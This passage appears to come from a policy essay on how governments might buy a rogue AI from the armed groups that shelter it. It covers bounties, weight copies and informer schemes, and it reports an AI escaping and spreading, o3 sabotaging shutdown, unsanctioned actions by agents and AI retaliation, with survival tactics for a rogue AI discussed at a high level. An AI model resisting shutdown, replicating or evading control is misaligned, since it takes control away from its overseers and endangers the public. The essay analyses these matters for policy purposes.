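Some evidence of demand comes from four crisis exercises that RAND began in spring 2025, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). Participants played the US president's senior security advisers. They first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories.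 In all four exercises, participants wanted to attack the AI. Their suggestions ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

This is only modest evidence. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts, and none had to spend real money. The AI in the exercise had also killed people, and a state might offer much less for one that paid its rent and had killed no one. The US reward for bin Laden, for example, rose fivefold only after the attacks of September 2001. But officials might pay early for an AI because they feared what it would do later. Karnofsky thinks the scale of the threat could easily stay ambiguous while the AI's headquarters grew, which would make an early offer harder to justify.

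Participants also discussed capturing copies of the AI to analyse. This raises the objection that a state might want to use the AI rather than destroy it. That would give the armed group reason to expect a better price, because a working copy is worth more than a wrecked building and the state can't get one with a missile strike. However, the AI might end up with a new protector. It could also offer its services directly to the state in return for safety, leaving the commander with no reward. A commander who foresaw this would have a reason to sell first.

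The objection is stronger when the protector is a government. It could use the AI instead of handing it over, much as Russian intelligence agencies have used the hackers they shelter.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Washington and Beijing both say they are worried about AI incidents. In September 2026, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical, but the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) adds no commitments.

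In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the US-China alert channel would carry prompt notices of serious incidents involving either country's models. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* reports that he gave no start date and did not explain how the two sides would handle alerts. It is also unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

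After Trump and Xi met again that month in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

None of these announcements includes a promise to help catch a rogue AI, to share a captured one or not to outbid the other side. A channel for notices about each country's own models may also be of little use if nobody knows who made the AI in the commander's building. The RAND exercises suggest that this uncertainty would matter a great deal. Participants wanted to cooperate quickly with China if the attacker was a rogue AI, but they would have treated a Chinese attack as an act of war. They thought preparing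 for both at once would be very difficult.

Outside experts do not expect the talks to go much further. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the talks should remain a modest exchange of technical practices, with nothing to negotiate. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, calls a grand bargain between the two countries neither realistic nor desirable. It does think that both now take the most extreme risks seriously, and notes that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for them. The talks are therefore reasonable evidence that both governments are concerned, but they reveal little about what either would give in exchange for a rogue AI.

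### The cost of stopping it another way

Vermeer considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread worldwide and threatened a catastrophe. He finds serious problems with every option.

| Option | How it would work | Main obstacles | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions high above the Earth | Electromagnetic pulses damage electronics and power grids | Buildings shield computers; a global effect could take hundreds of explosions | Widespread loss of power and communications; risk of nuclear retaliation |
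| Stopping internet routing | The largest network operators withdraw the routes that direct traffic | Most are probably outside the United States; the AI might build other routes | Disruption of finance, public safety and other services |
| Shutting down the domain name system | The 12 organisations that run its root servers switch them off | Stored records keep working for about a day; the AI could use numerical addresses | Much the same disruption |
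| Cutting physical connections | Crews disconnect major internet exchanges and undersea cables | More than 1,000 exchanges, over 600 active or planned cables, and many private links | Much the same, with some regions possibly cut off |
| "Digital vermin" | Self-copying programs use up the computing power the AI needs | The AI might learn to remove them | The programs might be hard to stop afterwards |
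| "Hunter/killer" AI | A second AI finds the first and deletes it | Safeguards might make it too weak to win | People might lose control of it too |

The nuclear option becomes more drastic as the target area grows. Vermeer estimates that one nuclear explosion would produce a strong electromagnetic pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take around 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. Even then, a windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field inside to about a tenth of its strength outside. Other nuclear powers might also think the United States was attacking them.

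An internet shutdown would be less destructive, but it would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from the machines it had reached, and organise this without the internet. Vermeer thinks programs designed to fight the AI are more likely to work, though they are still highly speculative.

But these costs do not apply to an AI in one known building. Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, and says that options such as cutting power to a data centre or a region would probably be better than nuclear pulses where the targets are known. A government that has found the commander's building could also raid or bomb it.

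The best alternative limits what a buyer should pay. As a rough illustration, let V be the value to a state of removing the AI, C the cost of a raid and q the chance that the raid succeeds. The raid is worth qV − C on average, while a certain handover at price R is worth V − R. The state should therefore pay no more than

(1−q)V + C

as long as the raid is worth attempting at all. If it isn't, the limit is V.

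Suppose V is $1 billion and C is $50 million. If the raid has a 90% chance of success, the state should pay at most $150 million for a handover. If the chance is 30%, the limit rises to $750 million. An AI in a lightly defended town may therefore earn its host a much smaller payment than one sheltered by a strong army.

But a commander who expects only a small reward might still sell his client. If a raid would be easy, the threat of one is credible, which raises P, the penalty he expects for keeping the client. The threat also lowers d, because he can't count on many more years of fees. Syria expelled Abdullah Öcalan mainly to end a Turkish threat, and nobody had to pay it more than Öcalan was worth.

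If the AI has spread widely, the state's alternatives are far more expensive, but the commander can hand over only what is in his own building. That might still be valuable, since the state would get a copy to study and perhaps payment records that led to other hosts, though it would be worth less than stopping the AI everywhere. The state would probably offer the most for an AI that had not spread but was too well defended to attack.

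### What states have paid for people

The closest precedent for a large cash payment is the reward for Saddam Hussein's sons, Uday and Qusay, whom US troops killed in Mosul in July 2003. Secretary of State Colin Powell approved $30 million, $15 million for each brother, for the person who gave the critical information. The White House (2003) called it the largest payment in the history of its reward programme, and said the government had paid quickly to show Iraqis that the coalition kept its promises.

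The informant received most of the money, and the United States relocated his family, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reward Paid in Tip-Off on Hussein’s Sons*. The State Department did not name him, but neighbours believed he was Sheik Nawaf Zaidan, who owned the house. If they were right, a host sold his guests for cash, almost exactly as an AI's host would under this argument. But the identification rests on local suspicion, and the host was a private individual, not a militia with territory to defend.

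Most informers receive far less. Guinness World Records' *Largest reward for counter-terrorism (paid)* also reports that the State Department paid about $10 million to 24 people from 1994 onwards, an average of just over $400,000. That total evidently excludes the Mosul reward. The government has since offered more than it did for the Hussein brothers, doubling its reward for Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, to $50 million in August 2025.

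| Wanted person | US reward | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Manuel Noriega, 1989 | $1 million | He took refuge in the Vatican's embassy, then surrendered |
| Osama bin Laden, 1998 to 2001 | $5 million, later $25 million | The Taliban refused to hand him over |
| Uday and Qusay Hussein, 2003 | $30 million | An informant led troops to them |
| Saddam Hussein, 2003 | Up to $25 million | US troops found him |
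| Nicolás Maduro, 2025 | $50 million | US forces seized him |

The United States did not expect to pay anyone a reward for Saddam because its own troops had found him, according to the NZ Herald's *Reward for Saddam's sons handed over*.

These sums are small compared with the force the United States was prepared to use. It invaded Panama to seize Noriega before offering any reward for him, and it went to war in Afghanistan after a $5 million offer failed to produce bin Laden. The record therefore supports the claim that states will threaten a great deal to get a client they badly want, but it gives much less reason to expect a huge cash offer.

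A reward may not need to be huge if there is also a threat. Take the protector from the earlier example, who earns $10 million a year, has a d of 0.9 and would lose $15 million by betraying his client. His future fees are worth $100 million. A $30 million reward leaves him $15 million after that loss, so he sells once the penalty he expects for keeping the client exceeds $85 million. If the client pays $50 million a year, the fees are worth $500 million and the penalty has to exceed $485 million. Karnofsky expects AIs to be able to make a lot of money, from trading for example, so an AI might be able to pay the larger fee.

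Governments would also have good reasons to keep the cash payment small. A militia could spend the money on weapons, and other armed groups that heard about the payout might take in a rogue AI in the hope of selling it. Critics would probably also say that a large payment favoured the worst offenders, as Colombia's constitutional court said of immunity for informers.

A host government would more likely want aid, diplomatic recognition or relief from sanctions. It might also want advanced AI chips, but these would be hard for Washington to offer. The Carnegie Endowment argues that the United States should reject any deal that eases its chip controls, even in return for stronger Chinese safety commitments. It would be hard to justify an exception for a government just caught sheltering a rogue AI.

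### Rival buyers

Two states might want the same AI, as the United States and China both wanted Chen Zhi. In principle, each state should offer up to the difference in value to it between having the AI and letting its rival have it. If a state thinks having the AI is worth 40, and that it would lose 60 if its rival got it, it should offer up to 100. Snyder and Durán Martínez reason in much the same way about two trafficking organisations bidding for one official's protection.

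But if both states only want to destroy the AI, neither loses when the other gets it. Each would be happy to let the other pay, so the price could fall. A bidding war is likely only if at least one state fears that the other will use the AI. The possibility of using it tends to raise the price, but it also makes it harder for the buyers to cooperate.

A rival could also shield the host by offering the commander money, weapons or diplomatic cover to keep the AI where it is, in return for access to it. That would reduce the penalty he expects from other states and give him a second income. Pakistani aid helped the Taliban in this way when they were under pressure to give up bin Laden. Shielding is a more serious problem for the argument than bidding, because a bidding war still ends with somebody buying the AI.

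Participants in the RAND exercises wanted a back channel to Beijing set up before any crisis, because they thought they could not deal with a rogue AI without international help. They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage while the United States was distracted. If the United States and China jointly demanded the AI, they would not have to bid against each other, and the commander would have no powerful rival to turn to. By late November 2026, the two governments had announced no plan to do so.

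## How an AI client would differ from a human one

The commander could meet a demand, even a joint one, only if he knew what was in his building and could deliver it. A militia that shelters a trafficker knows roughly who he is and can physically hand him over. With an AI, the militia might not know what its client is, and the machines it hands over might not hold the only copy. The militia might also gain more by keeping the AI than by selling it.

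### Hosts who do not know what they shelter

Karnofsky expects an AI's property to belong to humans on paper, so a host might deal only with human tenants. Suppose the commander believes he is renting to a foreign businessman who runs an ordinary online fraud. As in the earlier example, the tenant's future fees are worth $100 million and betraying him would cost $15 million. The commander guesses that the police would pay $1 million for a fraudster, so he keeps the tenant. If he knew that a government would pay $150 million for the AI, he would sell, because he would clear $135 million, which is more than the fees are worth.

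Concealment therefore protects the AI, but it also makes the AI look unimportant. Protectors tend to give up minor clients first, as Russia did with its money launderers, and a commander who needed even a small favour from the police might hand over the "fraudster" to get it. A disguised AI also can't tell the commander how useful or dangerous it is.

A state that has located the AI must tell the commander something about what it wants him to hand over. It has good reason to say very little, since it could offer him less for some stolen computers than for a rogue AI. But he might guess the truth from how badly the state wants them, or a rival state might tell him. A publicly announced reward would alert every host at once.

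Even specialists can miss what their own machines are doing. CyberScoop reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026. Its research system had been taking "unsanctioned" actions on the internet that could have harmed real people. AISI knew it was running AI models, while a militia that had rented out a locked room would know much less about what was happening inside.

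### Ten hosts and ten copies

Myanmar's army removed Bai Suocheng from the country when it put him on a plane to China, but a host who hands over an AI may be delivering only one of several copies. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A model that took 10,000 or more specialised chips to train can run on a few. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes tests in which models copied themselves between machines, but adds that an AI acting on its own initiative would face further barriers.

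Suppose ten hosts each shelter a complete copy of the AI, and each has a 30% chance of selling its copy to the state in a given year, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one sells is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, and the chance that all ten sell is 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.0006%. The state will therefore almost certainly learn that the AI exists, but it almost certainly won't get every copy that year.

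The state's chances improve with time if the AI cannot replace the hosts it loses. The chance that all ten hosts have sold rises to about 16% after five years and 75% after ten years. But on average only three of the ten would sell in the first year, so an AI that found three new hosts a year would roughly keep pace.

Real hosts would seldom make their decisions independently. The same AI pays them all, so a government that seized its money would cut every host's income at once, and a joint American and Chinese campaign would frighten them all at the same time. In the table below, each host still has a 30% chance of selling out the AI in an average year, and only the strength of the link between their decisions changes.

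| How the hosts are linked | At least one sells | All ten sell |
|---|---|---|
| Not linked | 97% | 0.0006% |
| Partly linked: in one year out of five, a campaign raises each host's chance to 90%; in other years it is 15% | 84% | 7% |
| Fully linked: either all sell or none does | 30% | 30% |

Links between an AI's hosts make the first betrayal less likely but a complete collapse of its protection much more likely. An AI that wanted to survive would therefore prefer hosts with little in common, and a state would prefer to act against all of them together.

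Information can link hosts too. A captured site may hold payment records or correspondence that lead the state to other sites. If each site leads to more than one new site on average, the discoveries can spread through most of the network. Hosts who know about one another may also inform the state because they fear that another host will do so first.

Whether a host gains by handing over his copy of the AI early depends on what the state wants. A state that wants a copy to study will pay most for the first one and much less for the second. If it wants the AI gone, the last copy is worth the most, because the AI can keep running as long as one copy remains. A host who knows he has the last copy can then hold out for a very high price.

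It is also unclear whether ten copies would behave as one client. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, notes that an AI might care only about itself and not about whether its copies succeed. The paper cites experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again, those that had already resisted shutdown resisted more. The paper interprets this as a sign that at least some models care about their copies. The evidence is thin, because o3 also resisted less after a small change in the wording of its instructions.

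If the AI's copies act as one, losing a single host is a modest setback, so the AI has little reason to pay any one host very well. If each copy looks after itself, it is in much the same position as a human fugitive, and it might even inform on the other copies in return for being left running.

### Keeping or reselling the weights

The commander could deliver the machines but keep a copy of the AI's weights on a hard drive, then try to run the AI himself or sell the weights to another state. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of model weights "an unsolved problem". Even if only a small group has had access to a model, it is extremely difficult to check that none of them has passed it on. Barnett is mostly concerned with governments and AI developers, which might at least admit inspectors, while an armed group probably wouldn't.

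A state that suspects the host has kept a copy of the AI will pay less for the handover. Let V again be the value to the state of removing the AI, and let s be the chance that the host has kept a copy that undoes the benefit. The handover is then worth only (1−s)V. If V is $1 billion and s is 40%, the state should pay no more than $600 million, even if it has no other way of stopping the AI.

Even an honest host gets the lower price, because he can't prove that he kept no copy of the AI. A dishonest host minds less, since he still has a copy to sell. Low offers will therefore put off honest hosts first and leave the buyer dealing with dishonest ones. The man who bought the blind horse in Naples had a similar problem, but he would have found out within a few days, while the buyer of an AI may take much longer to discover a hidden copy.

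The state could pay in instalments. Suppose it gives the host $30 million at once and $10 million a year for seven years, provided no further copy turns up. If the host multiplies a payment's value by 0.9 for each year he must wait, the package is worth about $77 million to him. If he doubts the government will keep paying and uses 0.5 instead, it is worth about $40 million. The instalments discourage him from selling another copy of the weights only while the remaining payments are worth more to him than a rival's offer.

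They would also work much better with a single host. If ten hosts had the same AI, a copy that appeared later could have come from any of them, and the state would have to either stop paying a host without proof that it had cheated or keep paying one that might have.

But keeping a copy also has drawbacks for the host. He is again sheltering something that powerful states want, and the AI may not obey him. The state that received the first copy can study it and prepare defences, which should reduce what a second buyer will pay. A state that only wanted something to study would not much mind that the host had kept a copy.

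### What an AI could earn for its host

Human clients often live off money they have made elsewhere, as Escobar did in prison. An AI could keep working as long as its host supplied electricity, and it could also do jobs for the host, such as breaking into a rival's network.

Some of the best evidence of this ability comes from a test described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI built a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. It gave three OpenAI models the goal of taking control of the research systems, without telling them how. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The successful models formed hypotheses about the systems, ran experiments and built their own tools. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2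 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The test is evidence of what the models can do, but it doesn't show whether they would choose to do it, because AISI told them to break in and had disabled their safeguards. The network was also easier to attack than many real ones would be. It had automated protection but no human defenders, and an error in its set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

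A successful break-in also doesn't mean that a model could manage hidden sites and armed landlords for years. In February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged that AI agents could not yet operate on their own for long enough to escape human control. Agents have become more capable since then, but 42.6 hours of unaided hacking still falls far short of running a business with a militia.

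The host should also compare the rogue AI with the AI he could get elsewhere. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove many of its safeguards. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. A long attack simulation cost about $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, but an estimated $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

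Extra software can further narrow the difference between AI models. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test by an American defence contractor in which only Claude Mythos broke all the way into a live network. A cheap software tool then closed the gap between Mythos and its competitors.

This makes a large difference to the protector's choice. Suppose the rogue AI earns its host $50 million a year, but an open model would earn him $35 million once the AI had gone. Keeping the AI adds only $15 million a year, which at d = 0.9 is worth $150 million instead of $500 million. With a $30 million reward and a $15 million cost of betrayal, he would sell once the expected penalty passed $135 million, not $485 million. He would also be rid of the foreign government's threats, since states are unlikely to threaten war over software that anyone can download.

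The advantage would also shrink over time. If a rogue AI escaped as the best model in the world and did not improve, free open models might match its hacking within about half a year. But AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will match the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

A few months' lead can be valuable in hacking, where an attacker can exploit a weakness before the defenders repair it. The host also can't reliably rent the best models for crime. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. A rogue AI might also have its own plans for making money, whereas an open model needs somebody to decide what it should do.

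A criminal group without technical staff would probably find the rogue AI much more valuable than a free, open model. A state intelligence agency could direct an open model itself, but it might still value the rogue AI's lead over such models.

### Whether a host would fear its client

Most fugitives lose much of their power to take revenge when they are caught, but an AI with copies elsewhere would not. It would have had time to learn the host's secrets, and it could publish his messages or attack his bank accounts. Few militias are likely to have defences as good as those in AISI's simulated network.

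This raises L, the cost of betrayal, in the protector's inequality. The host in the earlier example earns $10 million a year and is offered a $30 million reward. If he fears $100 million of damage from the AI's revenge, instead of a $15 million loss, the penalty needed to make him betray it rises from $85 million to $170 million. Moving an informer's family to another country, as the United States did after the killing of Saddam Hussein's sons, would protect them from gunmen but would not prevent this kind of damage.

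The AI might even have a sensible reason to retaliate, which is to warn its remaining hosts, much as a mafioso's reputation for violence discourages people from crossing him. Retaliating wouldn't recover the copy it has lost. An AI with one host and no other copies would have nobody left to warn and no way to retaliate.

Fear of a client can also lead people to turn on him. Escobar's partners did so when they saw that even men who paid him could be killed. A commander who thinks his AI client could ruin him at any time may decide that keeping it is as dangerous as selling it, and the AI would find it hard to prove that he was safe. AISI's test gives no evidence about whether an AI would take revenge.

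### Paying people who know where it is

Governments have some experience of paying for this kind of information. The closest model is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a bill on smuggled AI chips. It would give informers 10% to 30% of any fine over $1 million that their information leads to. Foreigners could claim the reward, and informers could report anonymously, though they might have to give their names to collect. Officials would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible. The Senate passed its version unanimously in May 2026, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026).

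An informer could earn an award of up to $60 million in a case involving a $100 million shipment, more than the United States offered for Maduro. Fines can reach twice the value of a transaction, according to IAPS's *Issue Brief*, a think tank's analysis of the bill, and several reported smuggling cases involved shipments worth more than $100 million, according to Lawfare.

This way of funding rewards would not work well for a rogue AI. IAPS acknowledges that informers have little incentive to come forward when the smuggler has no American presence and the authorities can't make him pay. A militia would be an extreme case of this, so the government would have to fund the rewards with public money, or perhaps with money it had seized from the AI.

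The bill also excludes anyone on the main US sanctions list, and it rewards individuals, not organisations. Under similar rules, many militia commanders could not claim a reward, but their guards and technicians could, as could the official who ignored the electricity bill. This would encourage the people around a commander to sell out the AI before he did. But a guard can usually provide only an address, and the state would still have to raid the building or threaten the commander.

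Such people may worry more about retaliation than about money. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that financial incentives played a part in 27% of its cases, although rewards were rarely available. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and fear of it discouraged people in more than 40% of cases. The chip bill would reinstate an employee who lost his job and give him twice his lost pay, but that would be of little use to someone whose employer has a private army. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests guaranteeing asylum to informers and their families, which would help a militia's technician much more.

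Some people will inform without a reward. In March 2025 an anonymous tip led Singapore to arrest three people accused of smuggling $390 million worth of AI servers. But a determined organisation can limit what each member knows and work to keep them loyal, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) expresses doubt that incentives would always overcome these measures.

An informer may also distrust the state offering the money. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would protect and reward people who reported hidden chips or undeclared data centres to the coalition or to any member state. If the United States and China both belonged, an informer could approach whichever he trusted more, and the treaty would protect him either way.

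### Immunity for hosts

The chip bill offers no immunity from prosecution. It also generally bars awards for information obtained through a crime, with exceptions such as a reasonable belief that reporting was necessary to prevent serious financial harm. This is a problem for a host, who usually knows about the AI because he has been illegally sheltering it. Colombia's 1993 decree addressed the same problem by promising informers that prosecutors would not use their statements against them.

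Immunity for a rogue AI's host could be narrower than Colombia's. It could cover sheltering the AI and accepting its money, but not killings or other crimes. This limit would answer some of the objections Colombia's constitutional court raised, though a commander wanted for murder would find the offer less attractive. A host who honestly thought the AI was human should be easier to forgive.

Governments would also have to decide how many hosts could receive immunity. If only the first host to come forward gets it, all of them have a reason to hurry. But once one has claimed it, the others gain nothing by surrendering, and the state still wants their copies. An offer that becomes less generous every month would make hosts hurry while still giving the slower ones a reason to surrender. The promise would have to bind every government that might prosecute, or a host could escape an American court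 only to face a Chinese one.

### False claims and rewards for sheltering

Anyone could download an open model, make it misbehave and offer it to a government as a rogue AI. The chip bill lets officials bar people who repeatedly submit reports that are not credible, and a scheme for rogue AI would need something similar. The company that had lost the model could also compare its weights with the ones on offer. A match would show that they were genuine, but not that they were the only copy.

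Payment should therefore depend as far as possible on things a government can check. Machines and chips are easier to count than files. A host can also supply payment records and the names of other hosts, which investigators can check before paying. The government could pay the rest later in instalments.

A reward scheme could also tempt people to take in a rogue AI so that they could turn it in for the reward. IAPS considers the same worry about chip smuggling and thinks staged violations are highly unlikely, because the rewards come only from penalties that the wrongdoer pays, so two partners who staged a violation would lose more in fines than they gained. A reward paid from public funds would not have this protection.

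The worst arrangement would be a fixed payment for each copy. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so a host with one AI could make nine more and claim ten rewards. A government could instead make a single payment for each site, subtract the fees the host had already taken, and refuse to pay anyone who had helped the AI escape or copy itself. It could also reduce the payment with each month the host had knowingly sheltered the AI.

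These rules would discourage people from sheltering an AI to collect the reward, but would also give some existing hosts less reason to come forward. A commander who had knowingly kept an AI for three years would have the most useful records but would gain the least from handing them over. Governments might do best to apply the strict rules only to people who take in an AI after the scheme begins, and to offer earlier hosts better terms for a few months.
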